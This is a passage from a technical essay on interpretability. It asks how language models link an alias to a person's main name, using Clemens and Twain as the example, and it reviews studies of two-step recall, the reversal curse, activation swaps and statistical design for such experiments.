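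The one difference between the two questions is that "The performer of" specifies the first step, while nothing in "Samuel Clemens grew up in" refers to his pen name, so the model would have to recall it unprompted. This is plausible, since Geva and colleagues found that models collect many facts about a person at the last token of the name, before they process the rest of the question.

### Signs that a link should leave

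| Sign | How to look for it |
|---|---|
| "Mark Twain" becomes readable before "Hannibal" | Decode the activations layer by layer |
| Recall takes more layers under the alias | Compare the layers at which "Hannibal" emerges for the two names |
| Recall depends on the direction in which the model learned the identity | Teach some aliases with the alias first and others with the main name first |
| A model that loses the identity also loses the hometown | Disrupt recall of "Clemens is Twain", then ask where Clemens grew up |

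Each sign can have another cause. For example, a rare alias that the model recognises slowly would also need more layers. Experiments on ordinary two-step questions give some idea of how reliable these signs are.

### Two-step recall in a network with known training data

When a large model answers a two-step question correctly, its training text may have stated the answer directly. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, avoided this problem by training small 8-layer networks from scratch on invented facts. Their data had 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each a single token with no meaning. Every entity had 20 facts, each linking it to another entity through a relation, for 40,000 facts in all. A two-step question gave one entity and two relations, and the network had to output the entity at the end of the chain.

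Ye and colleagues trained the network on all 40,000 facts individually and on 273,600 two-step questions built from 95% of the facts. The other 5%, the isolated facts, were never part of a two-step question in training. The test questions combined facts in new ways, and some used isolated facts.

The network first memorised the facts and the training questions but answered very few new questions. It then learned to answer new questions that combined the practised facts. Much later, it also learned to answer questions that began with an isolated fact, but it never learned to answer questions that ended with one.

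To locate the bridge entity, Ye and colleagues swapped activations between questions. In an everyday version, the donor question might be "*Emma*, author, birthplace" and the recipient "*Imagine*, performer, year of birth". They copied the donor's activation at "author" into the recipient at "performer". If that activation represents Jane Austen in a form the network can use, the output should be 1775, her birth year. Since 1775 answers neither original question, the swap can't have worked by carrying over a finished answer.

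From the second phase on, these swaps worked in the middle layers, at the token for the first relation. In the first phase they almost never worked, although the bridge entity was already easy to read from the activations. Ye and colleagues measured how readable it was by translating the layer-5 activation into the network's vocabulary and counting how often the top word was the bridge entity.

| | Phase 1: memorising | Phase 2: new combinations | Phase 3: isolated facts as the first step |
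|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity readable, practised facts | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Bridge entity readable, isolated facts | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| Swaps between questions | Almost never work | Work for practised facts | Work for both |

The bridge entity is readable so early because the network also learned each fact individually. The input up to "*Emma*, author" is the same whether or not a second relation follows, so the network computes the same activation in both cases, and learning single facts trained it to output "Jane Austen" there.

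Ye and colleagues also compared activations for one bridge entity across many questions. The activations were scattered in the first phase and clustered as the network began to answer new combinations. Activations from isolated facts joined the cluster later, at about the time the network began to answer questions that started with such facts. When the researchers trained a Qwen2.5 network with 1.5 billion parameters on the same data, clusters formed early but accuracy on new combinations rose only gradually. They conclude that clustering is necessary but not sufficient for two-step recall.

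The evidence that the clustering is necessary is weaker, because it comes from the timing. Nobody broke up the clusters in a trained network to see whether its answers failed. The score also compares each activation only with the average for its own entity, so it could rise just because all activations had moved closer together.

### Readable, similar and usable codes

Even if a decoder writes "Mark Twain" when given the activation for "Samuel Clemens", the model may not use a link between the names. In the first phase of Ye and colleagues' training, the bridge entity was readable in 92.1% of cases, but the network could make almost no use of it. Similar representations don't establish such a link either, since the Qwen2.5 network had well-formed clusters before it could reliably answer the questions.

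A network can also use a bridge entity that it can't give as an answer. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues removed the individual training examples of the practised facts but kept the two-step questions built from them. At first the network could still give some of the removed facts when asked directly, so it represented the bridge entity in a readable form. It then lost this ability while its accuracy on two-step questions kept rising.

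A language model given the name Clemens might likewise use Twain's code to recall Hannibal but be unable to say that Clemens is Twain. Pythia-12B's near-chance answers about identity are therefore weaker evidence against a link than they seemed. The parallel is imperfect, because biographies give a language model plenty of practice at predicting "Twain" after "Clemens".

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest controlled equivalent of a swap between two names in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained the same kind of network on the same kind of data, then replaced the activation for a bridge entity with one for the same entity reached through a different fact. This is like replacing the activation for Lennon as the performer of *Imagine* with one for Lennon as the husband of Yoko Ono, then checking whether the network still gives his year of birth. These replacements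 usually failed early in training but began to succeed as the network learned to answer new questions. Random noise in the same position lowered accuracy, so the network was using the activation there.

A model can therefore produce interchangeable activations when it reaches one entity by two routes, though in this experiment it did so only after training well beyond the point of memorisation. By analogy, a model could recall every fact about Twain under both names even if its activations for the two names weren't interchangeable.

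Zhang and colleagues also show that comparing activations across layers can miss a bridge entity. They compared the activation for a bridge entity at layer 5 with the activation at layer 1 when the input named the entity directly. The average cosine similarity was −0.003, even though the network could use the bridge entity in many questions. Similarly, if a model does not retrieve Twain's code at "Clemens" until layer 12, that activation may be very different from the one for "Twain" at layer 4.

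### Why knowing both facts is not enough

The networks never learned to answer two-step questions that ended with an isolated fact, although they had learned both facts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the networks learn single facts, with the lower layers finding the answer and the upper layers only converting it into an output. In support of this, a linear map from layer 5 to the last layer was nearly perfect for single facts but much less accurate for two-step questions.

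In a two-step question, the network doesn't identify the bridge entity until its middle layers, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They can do this only for facts that served as second steps in training. If the same is true of language models, a model could store the facts that Twain grew up in Hannibal and that Clemens is Twain, but hold the hometown in earlier layers than the ones that identify Clemens as Twain.

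Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation by sending activations through the same layers twice, so that the layers that store the facts also receive the bridge entity. These looped networks correctly answered 74 to 97% of questions that ended with an isolated fact and 54 to 84% of questions in which both facts were isolated. The ranges cover two network designs and both invented and natural-language data. The cosine similarity between the two activations for the bridge entity rose from −0.003 to 0.81.

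Looping doesn't always help. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained networks to predict every token, as language models do, instead of only the answer, and tested them on questions whose bridge entity had appeared in no two-step example. A looped network and a standard one both answered almost none correctly. A new design that passes the bridge entity to the second loop as an ordinary input token did almost perfectly in two of its three versions, but only when trained on answers alone. When it was trained on every token, its accuracy rose and then declined.

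Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same dependence on practice in models trained on ordinary sentences. They trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. When the biographies contained no two-step sentences, the models correctly answered about 97% of direct questions but only about 1% of two-step questions such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" Adding two-step sentences about some of the people raised accuracy on two-step questions to as much as 76% for those people, but never above 2% for everyone else.

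The 76% may not reflect two steps of recall either. The added sentences covered the people in the test, so the models may have stored the combined facts directly. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations tied to particular people. Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording. Sentences that named the friend left accuracy at 2% when used alone, whereas natural-language sentences that omitted the friend raised it to 54%.

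For Twain, "Samuel Clemens, better known as Mark Twain, grew up in Hannibal" names the bridge entity, and "Samuel Clemens grew up in Hannibal" leaves it out. If the results carry over, the shorter sentence better trains the model to recall the hometown through a link. But it also states the hometown under the alias, so the model could store a separate copy of the fact and never use the link.

### The order in which Twain and Hannibal appear

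In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that models take two steps in order. They wrote 82,020 questions like the one about *Imagine* for six Llama and Pythia models. To exclude guesses and shortcuts, they discarded any question that a model answered correctly when given only "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of *Imagine* is". They then used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity and the answer at each layer.

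The method found the bridge entity at the last token of "*Imagine*" in 41 to 78% of cases. When the 40-layer Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared there at layer 7.7 on average, and the answer first appeared at the end of the prompt at layer 16.9. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared at a later layer for questions the model got wrong than for those it got right. Biran and colleagues suspected that these models identified Lennon too late to use the layers that held facts about him.

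They tested this with back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer to an earlier one in the same prompt so that the model can process it again. For 32 to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one choice of layers and token produced the right answer. However, they searched for a working choice separately for each question, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs of layers to try. The experiment shows that extra processing can help, but the success rate overstates how often the model failed because a step came too late.

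Back-patching could also be useful for names. If the model doesn't retrieve its representation of Twain at "Clemens" until layer 12, copying that activation back to layer 5 would let it pass through the layers that recall facts about Twain. A researcher should choose the two layers by experimenting on other people's aliases, and check that the same procedure doesn't make "Greensboro" just as likely. Even if the patch works and passes this check, the result would be as consistent with slow recognition of the alias as with a stored link between the names.

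More recent results weaken the case for relying on order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined questions with two to four steps in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. These are the average layers at which entities first became readable in Llama 3, for questions it answered correctly.

| Steps in the question | First bridge entity, at the subject's last token | Final answer, at the end of the prompt |
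|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With four steps, the answer appeared before the first bridge entity. In Liu and colleagues' explanation, the model recalls many entities associated with the context in early layers, then selects among them in later layers. Disturbing the early activations near the end of the prompt strongly affected the answer in GPT-J, so this early recall influences the output in at least one model. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3.

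The inversion did not occur in two-step questions, the kind relevant to aliases. But this comparison is between two positions, the subject and the end of the prompt, and a model might carry out both steps of an alias question at a single position, the last token of the name. At the subject's last token, GPT-J's answers to two-step questions first became readable at layer 3.8 on average, before the bridge entities, which became readable at layer 4.4. The difference is small and the data are noisy, and after Liu and colleagues filtered out unreliable descriptions, later entities in the chain tended to appear at deeper layers.

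The expected order can also arise without a link. A model may store "also known as Mark Twain" and "grew up in Hannibal" as two separate facts about Clemens. If it recalls the pen name more strongly, "Mark Twain" will be readable a few layers before "Hannibal", even though the model never uses the pen name to find the town.

### Comparing aliases with descriptions

Suppose a model answers questions about Samuel Clemens well but fails on questions about "the author of *Huckleberry Finn*", even though it can identify the author as Twain. If it reached answers about Clemens, such as his hometown of Hannibal, by identifying him as Twain late in the network, both kinds of question should be hard for the same reason. Its success with "Clemens" would therefore suggest that it doesn't depend on a late link from that name to Twain.

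The argument depends on late links being hard to use. The invented-fact experiments support this, and so does a test of ordinary pretraining by Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*. The test put all the facts in the prompt, which gave three people's birth years and then linked three other people to the first three with sentences such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model had to complete "Bob was born in the year of" without writing out any reasoning. Guessing among the three years would be correct 33.3% of the time.

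Allen-Zhu tested models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, most of them trained on a trillion tokens. When the prompt stated a person's birth year directly and contained no other text, every model found it at least 99% of the time. On the two-step question, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers beat guessing by more than five points. They reached about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences. Because the facts were in the prompt, the test does not directly measure how models use facts stored in training. The models are also small compared with the leading models of late 2026, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn the skill.

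Comparing aliases with descriptions is fair only if both prompts require the same fact about the entity. "Samuel Clemens grew up in the town of" and "The author of *Huckleberry Finn* grew up in the town of" both require Twain's hometown, so any difference must come from how the model identifies Twain or from a shortcut. The model should also answer each step correctly when asked separately. Biran and colleagues' filters would help remove shortcuts, such as a direct association between *Huckleberry Finn* and Hannibal, which would make the description look easier to resolve than it is.

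Even with this matching, a model could use a link for the alias and still do worse on the description. It may have had more practice with the alias, because biographies switch between a writer's two names far more often than they use a particular description of him. In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, the result was 1% without this kind of practice and 76% with it. A link could also exist without being late, because the model may identify Clemens earlier than it identifies the author of a book. A name is often shorter and doesn't require the model to combine a title with a relation.

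If a model does well on aliases but poorly on descriptions, a late link is less likely, but the result doesn't favour a shared code over separate copies. Separate copies would produce the same pattern, because a model that stores "Clemens, Hannibal" needs only one step for the alias. Equal performance on both is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned to use late links or may know both answers directly.

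Invented aliases let researchers control for practice. A researcher could teach a model one new name and one new description for each of several hundred famous people, using the same number of sentences for each and no other facts. If the model then recalled hometowns from the names but not from the descriptions, the difference couldn't be due to unequal practice.

### Disrupting the identity

The most direct test is to disrupt the model's recall that Clemens is Twain and see what else fails. If the model relies on a stored link between the names, it should fail to recall Twain's hometown when asked about "Clemens" but still recall it when asked about "Mark Twain". It should also still recall the facts it knows only under "Clemens". If those facts disappear too, the intervention has probably damaged the model's representation of the name "Clemens" itself.

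One test for a link is to switch off, at "Clemens", the contributions of the layers in which "Mark Twain" first becomes readable there. If there is a link, this should stop the model from recalling the facts it stores under Twain, but not the alias-only facts. Switching off the same layers at "Mark Twain", where no link is needed, would show how much damage the intervention does in any case. Erasing Twain's code from the activation at "Clemens" isn't enough, because the model would lose the hometown whether the code got there through a link or through ordinary recognition of the name.

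Another approach is to redirect the identity, for example by briefly training the model on the false statement that Samuel Clemens is O. Henry. If the model stores a link between the names, it should then give Clemens's hometown as Greensboro, but if it stores separate copies of the facts, it should still answer Hannibal. Greensboro would be stronger evidence of a link than a failure to answer, since general damage to the model is unlikely to produce O. Henry's hometown. But the new training could also change how the early layers process "Clemens", so that the name leads straight to O. Henry's representation. An answer of Greensboro would therefore rule out separate copies as the main source of the answer but would not establish a link.

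A link between the names may have contributed even if the model still answers "Hannibal" after the disruption. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-step questions after researchers removed the first fact. A model can also have both a link between the names and a weak direct association between Clemens and Hannibal. The test therefore needs many names, and it should measure how much more often the shared facts fail than the alias-only ones.

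The intervention also has to affect the information the model uses, not only the names it can output. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, a network kept using bridge entities whose names it could no longer output. An intervention that only stops the model from outputting "Mark Twain" after "Samuel Clemens is" could therefore leave a working link between the names intact.

### Links learned in one direction

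A model may learn that Clemens is Twain without learning that Twain is Clemens. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". They stated some facts with the name first and others with the description first, using 30 paraphrases of each fact.

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
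|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

In the reverse direction, the right name was no more probable than a random one from the training data. GPT-4 had a milder form of the problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked about those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son. Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they couldn't see GPT-4's training data, which presumably names the celebrity first in most cases.

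To recall Hannibal from "Samuel Clemens" through a stored link, a model must have learned to get from the alias to the main name. It can learn this from "Samuel Clemens is Mark Twain", which trains it to predict "Mark Twain" from the alias. In "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens", the alias is what the model is trained to predict, and if the sentence ends there, the model gets almost no training in predicting anything from "Clemens". A model that has seen only the second order should therefore fail to recall Twain's facts under the alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results from teaching models invented aliases by fine-tuning fit this prediction, since definitions that put the alias last worked very poorly.

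If recall depends on the order of the names in the identity statement, that is stronger evidence against separate copies than for a stored link. A model that learned the hometown separately under each name doesn't need the identity statement, so its order shouldn't matter. But a statement with the alias first could either create a link or train the early layers to turn the alias directly into Twain's code, and both would make recall depend on the order. With real names, frequency could also affect the result, because an alias that often comes first in a sentence is probably more common overall.

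The two test sentences must also mean the same thing. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B in "A is B" doesn't always give a valid reversal, and that each relation needs its proper inverse. For example, swapping the names in "Mark Twain was born Samuel Clemens" gives the false sentence "Samuel Clemens was born Mark Twain." A fair reversal would be "Samuel Clemens became known as Mark Twain."

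Changes in training can reduce the reversal curse. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping the words within each name in order, and the models did far better on reversal tasks. Other methods hide part of a sentence and train the model to fill it in. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) used one of these to raise Gemma-3 4B's accuracy on reversed facts about invented celebrities from near zero to 45.0%. Accuracy fell to zero when the model was never trained to predict the item that answers the reversed question.

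Coda-Forno and colleagues then asked whether the repaired models stored a fact and its reverse as one entry or two. They compared the activations for each just before the model answered and found them far apart. A linear probe also found no consistent difference that would convert one into the other. They interpret this as two separate entries, one for each direction. But the two activations lead to different answers, "Daphne Barrington" in one case and the film in the other, so they should be some distance apart even if both draw on a single stored fact.

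If a model stores the two directions separately, it may have one link from Twain to Clemens and another from Clemens to Twain. Removing the first, which produces "Samuel Clemens" after "Mark Twain was born", could leave the second in place, and the model needs the second to give the hometown. The disruption test must therefore target the link from alias to main name.

### Identities stated only in the prompt

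Berglund and colleagues found no reversal curse when the statement was in the prompt instead of the training data. A prompt can also supply a link that the model can't have stored. For example, a researcher could write "Tolver Quist is Mark Twain. Maren Dask is O. Henry. Tolver Quist grew up in the town of". Quist is an invented name, so the model can connect it to Hannibal, Twain's hometown, only through the first sentence.

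The activation at the second "Quist" can contain information about Twain, but the activation at the first can't, because the model hasn't yet processed "Mark Twain". Researchers can use this case to check their tests. If their decoder can't find Twain at the second "Quist" in a model that answers "Hannibal", its failure to find him at "Clemens" is only weak evidence that the information is missing there.

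Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, worked out how models keep such pairs apart. A typical prompt placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city, and then asked where one of them lives. They proposed that the model adds a marker, which they call a binding vector, to each name and each country:

activation = what the item is + which pair it belongs to

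The model assigns "Alice" and "France" markers for one pair, and "Bob" and "Thailand" markers for another. To answer a question about Bob, it retrieves the country whose marker matches his. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the markers by averaging activations over many prompts, then used that difference to swap the markers in a Llama model with 30 billion parameters.

| Markers exchanged | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
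|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

After one exchange, the model put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. A second exchange restored the match and therefore the correct answers. Random vectors had almost no effect.

These pairs join a person to a country, and nobody in the experiment has two names. A researcher could try the same swap on the prompt about Quist and Dask. If the model uses binding vectors for identities too, swapping them between "Mark Twain" and "O. Henry" should make it answer "Greensboro" for Quist. The swap should include the token after each name, because Feng and Steinhardt also found binding information there.

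The prompt should also contain only a few pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a later study of nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, found that models rely partly on an item's position in the list to retrieve its partner. It reports that this works well for items near the beginning or end but becomes unreliable in the middle, where models depend more on two other mechanisms. With a long list of identities, exchanging one kind of marker might therefore have little effect even if the model was using the links.

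A link stated in the prompt may not behave like one stored in the weights, because the model can attend to the sentence that states it. Some models may also fail to use the stated link. Allen-Zhu's models could retrieve a stated birth year almost perfectly but could rarely follow a "same year" sentence to it. "Tolver Quist is Mark Twain" requires a similar step, followed by recall from training. The case is therefore useful for checking a method only in models that answer "Hannibal" for Quist and "Greensboro" for Dask.

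## Reading the results together

Each test described so far can give the same result under at least two of the three arrangements, but combinations of results distinguish them better. In the table below, the swaps put each name's activation into a prompt about a matched stranger such as O. Henry. One-sided facts are those the model reliably recalls under only one of the two names.

| Combination of results | Shared code | Link | Separate copies |
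|---|---|---|---|
| Names closer than strangers, and a person probe transfers, before the model adds facts; equal recovery for both names at all layers; few one-sided facts | Strong support | Little support | Little support |
| Similarity and probe transfer begin in the middle layers; equal recovery from there on; early alias activations fail when moved past those layers | Support from those layers on | Strong support, if the model follows the link at the name | Little support |
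| Names no closer than strangers; alias recovery collapses in late layers while the main name's holds; bearer readable only at the final token | Evidence against, at the name | Strong support, if the model follows the link at the final token | Little support |
| Attribute probes transfer but the person probe doesn't; equal recovery on facts known under both names; many one-sided facts in both directions; no sign of a link | Evidence against a complete code | Evidence against | Strong support |
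| High similarity, but swaps with the alias fail | Evidence against, at that layer | Possible | Possible |
| Person probe transfers, but swapping the directions it uses has no effect | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Swaps succeed, but the names are no closer than strangers | Possible, if the code is small | Possible | Possible |
| Everything matches from layer 10 on, with no tests of earlier layers | Support from layer 10 on | Possible, if the model follows the link earlier | Possible |

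### Combinations that favour one arrangement

In the first row, the early timing and the scarcity of facts known under only one name are evidence against separate copies for each name. A link from the alias to the main name is still possible, but the model would have to identify the alias and retrieve the main name within a few layers.

The second row describes a link that the model follows at the name. A rare alias that the model recognises slowly would produce much the same curves. To distinguish these cases, the swaps should include facts known only under the alias.

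In the third row, the alias's collapse in late layers is the main evidence for a link. Without that collapse, the readable bearer is weak evidence, because bridge entities were readable in the networks Ye and colleagues trained well before the networks could use them.

The fourth row depends on gaps in both directions, because facts known only under the main name could just mean that a link sometimes fails. Most of this row consists of things that researchers looked for and didn't find, so it also depends on the tests being sensitive enough to find them.

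### Combinations that mislead

Suppose "Clemens" is much closer to "Twain" than to "O. Henry" at layer 12, but inserting it into O. Henry's prompt never produces "Hannibal", while inserting "Twain" does. Then what the "Clemens" and "Twain" activations share at that layer isn't enough to recall the hometown. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often similarity scores mislead in a related case, linear maps between the activations of two language models. The first test accepted a map if it reconstructed unseen activations well or if the two sets of activations had a high CKA. It accepted 12 of 20 deliberately false maps, because rotating a map at random leaves CKA unchanged. The second test disturbed an activation in one model, carried the disturbance through the map to the other model and compared the effects on their outputs. It rejected every false map and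 accepted the true one in all four settings.

A failed swap counts only against that layer and token, though, since the final token may get its information from somewhere else.

A probe can transfer well without any causal effect because later layers may never use what it finds, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this problem in Gemma-2-9B with a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and ranked the features twice, by how closely they matched the probe's direction and by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. Removing features from both lists changed 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features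 found only on the probe list changed 6% of the answers, and removing random features changed 1%.

When the features were ranked on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the contrast was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%. The features that mattered only to the probe therefore also had some effect. For names, a researcher should swap the directions that a person probe uses and treat a null result as inconclusive, because the model may also hold the same information in other directions.

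Successful swaps with low similarity are easier to explain, because a shared code can be a small part of two otherwise different activations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that two representations can serve a task equally well while differing in everything the task doesn't need. It also proves that representations with identical information serve every task equally well, but only for a system that can extract all of that information. A model's later layers may not be able to do so, so this result doesn't contradict the failed swaps above.

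Such swaps could also succeed with separate copies. Partial swaps in the layers before the facts appear would help distinguish the two explanations.

The last row depends on which layers researchers examine. In the imaginary model that adds Twain's code in layers 6 to 10, researchers who start at layer 10 would correctly find that the names share a code there, but they would be wrong to conclude that the model never needed a link.

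### Three invented pairs

The three pairs of names below and their numbers are invented. The model has 24 layers, and each swap puts one name's activation into a prompt about a matched stranger.

Inserting almost any other name will weaken the stranger's answer, which moves the margin towards "Hannibal" even if "Hannibal" gains nothing. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, recommends separating this general effect of a swap from the part that depends on what the activation represents. In these examples, a recovery score of 0 therefore corresponds to the margin after inserting an unrelated third person's name. For both names, a score of 1 corresponds to the margin in the main name's own prompt, so that the two scores are on the same scale.

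| Invented pair | Alias, layer 10 | Main name, layer 10 | Alias, layer 18 | Main name, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

In pair A, patching in either name's activation makes the model recall the facts almost equally well at both layers. The model evidently doesn't depend on following a link between the names at the final token, because the alias would then have failed at layer 18. The simplest explanation is that the two names share a representation from layer 10 on, but separate copies for each name would also fit these four results.

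A training experiment could overturn that conclusion. A researcher would teach the model a new hometown under the main name only, changing just the layers after layer 10, and then ask for the hometown under the alias. If both names lead to a common code at layer 10, the model should also give the new hometown for the alias. If it still gives the old one, separate copies become the better explanation. Matched strangers should keep their old hometowns, since otherwise the training has simply made the model name the new town for everyone. Even if the results support a common code, the model could still have followed a link between the names before layer 10, which only tests of earlier layers could detect.

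In pair B, patching in the alias's activation works at layer 10 but almost completely fails at layer 18, while the results for the main name barely change. The bearer of the main name also becomes readable only late, at the final token. Together, these results indicate that the model follows a link from the alias to the main name after it has read the question. Testing facts the model knows only under the alias could overturn this conclusion. The model needs no link to recall those facts, so patching in the alias's activation at layer 18 should still retrieve them. If that also fails, the model probably collects everything it knows about this alias before layer 18, whether or not it uses a link.

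In pair C, the alias recovers 0.80 on facts the model can state under both names and 0 on facts it can state only under the main name. The main name recovers both kinds. This looks like the model has separate copies of the facts, with some never copied to the alias. The result rules out a complete shared code that the alias reliably reaches.

But the zero adds less evidence than it seems to, because the researcher chose facts that the model fails to recall under the alias. A failure in the stranger's prompt nearly repeats that original check. The same pattern could also appear if the model links the alias to Twain only in its late layers. Zhang and colleagues' networks could use a bridge entity only for facts available in their upper layers, and a model that reaches Twain late might likewise recover some of his facts and miss others. To test this, a researcher could copy the alias's activation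 from a late layer back to an early one. If the missing facts then appear, and a stranger's facts don't, the alias did lead to the main name's records, and the conclusion that the model keeps separate copies is wrong. The missing facts might also appear after the researcher strengthens the signal that marks a name as familiar, which would mean that the model already had access to them.

### Counting people instead of prompts

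Suppose a study covers 40 people, with eight facts per person and six wordings per fact. It produces 1,920 recovery scores, but Twain's 48 scores all depend on how the model learned the same two names. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) warns that treating several interventions on one example as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow. If two scores for the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent scores by a factor of

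1 + (48 − 1) × 0.3 = 15.1

The 1,920 scores then carry as much information as about 127 independent ones, and an interval that ignores the correlation is almost four times too narrow.

The remedy is to treat each person as one unit. A researcher first averages each person's scores, then draws 40 people at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and averages the sample. Gopal and colleagues repeated this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting averages form the interval. If Twain and O. Henry serve as each other's matched strangers, they should be drawn as a pair.

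This interval reflects how the result might vary with new people, but not with new wordings. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) handled a similar problem in a dataset of 300 answers about each of 20 secret words. It resampled whole words first, and then words and prompts together. A study of names with only six wordings could do the same with people and wordings.

The two names should also be compared within each person. For pair A, the alias's score minus the main name's is −0.03 at layer 10. Across a whole study, an average difference near zero doesn't show that the two names are equivalent, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. The researcher has to decide beforehand what difference would be negligible, perhaps 0.1, and can claim equivalence only if the whole interval for the average difference lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

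In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), swapping activations during a model's written reasoning changed which candidate answer it mentioned next, but changed the final answer in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The paper doesn't treat this as evidence that the final answer is insensitive to the swapped activation, because nobody had decided in advance how small a difference would count as no effect.

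How many people such a claim requires depends on how much they differ. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the recovery score as an average over a stated population of inputs and interventions. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest interval of width ±ε that holds with probability 1 − δ needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests. With one averaged score per person, ±0.1 at 95% confidence takes 185 people. The difference between two scores can range from −1 to 1, which quadruples the number to 738. These are worst-case figures. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, a conventional interval reaches ±0.1 with about 35 people, still more than the 12 to 24 pairs in Gopal and colleagues' tests.

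The formula holds only if the researcher fixes the number of people in advance. Checking the results after every ten people and stopping when they look good makes the interval invalid, but Asiaee provides other intervals that allow repeated checking. The formula also needs scores between 0 and 1, so Asiaee changes scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1, which can make noise look like an effect. If a swap does nothing and random errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, replacing the negative scores with 0 gives an average of about 0.08. Pair B's 0.10 at layer 18 could therefore come from noise alone, so researchers should report the original scores too.

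### Choosing layers and people

Choosing the best layer and reporting its score on the same people inflates recovery scores, as it does similarity scores. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) shows how large this inflation can be. It measured how well a model's activations separated 16 pairs of contrasting prompts along the direction that separated them best. For harmful content in Llama-3.2-3B, the score was 8.37, but resampling the pairs gave a 95% interval of 3.64 to 7.95. The reported score was above the interval because the method had picked the direction that best fit those particular pairs.

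Resampling people doesn't correct for this if the choice of layer stays the same in every resample. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) states that its own intervals have this limit, since they treat the selected attention heads as fixed. Eftekharizadeh uses a stricter procedure, with one set of examples to develop the method, a second to fix the remaining choices, and a third for a single final analysis. Eftekharizadeh chooses the layer by measuring what the activations contain, never by the outcome of the intervention. For Twain and Clemens, a researcher could choose the layers with a person probe on one group of people, then run the swaps on another group.

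Requiring a model to recall several facts under both names leaves mostly famous people with well-known aliases in the sample. These aliases are the most likely to share a representation with the person's other name, and also the most likely to have separately stored copies of the facts. The results therefore describe aliases the model has learned well, and researchers should report how many people each knowledge check removed and how well known the remaining people are.

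Recovery scores are unreliable when the gap between the donor and recipient margins is small, but dropping those cases filters the sample further. A researcher can instead keep them by adding up the margin changes across people and dividing by the sum of the gaps, which prevents any one small gap from producing an enormous score. This gives more weight to people with large gaps, so the two methods are worth comparing.

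### When an average hides a mixture

If half the people in a study resemble pair A and half resemble pair B, the alias's average recovery is 0.76 at layer 10 and 0.445 at layer 18. No one in the study shows this gradual decline with depth, so the average could wrongly suggest that the model uses a link for part of its answer. A narrow confidence interval wouldn't reveal the problem, since it describes only the average.

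Pair C shows that some facts about a person can be known under both names and others under only one. With equal numbers of each, the alias would average 0.40, which might look like a weak shared code. The two kinds of fact therefore need separate scores.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that results varied widely even in simple tasks. In GPT-2 Small, the effect of intervening on one connection typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its average. When they resampled the prompts and searched again for the set of connections responsible for a task, the amount of overlap between the resulting sets sometimes fell into distinct groups. Several different sets could explain the behaviour equally well, but Méloux and colleagues caution that a few borderline connections might also produce this grouping.

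The first step is to plot one curve per person. To check that the differences between people are real, a researcher can split each person's facts into two halves. If the people whose aliases fail at layer 18 in one half also fail in the other, the model probably does use a different mechanism for them, and the analysis should treat them as a separate group. If the groups change between halves, the apparent mixture is mostly noise.

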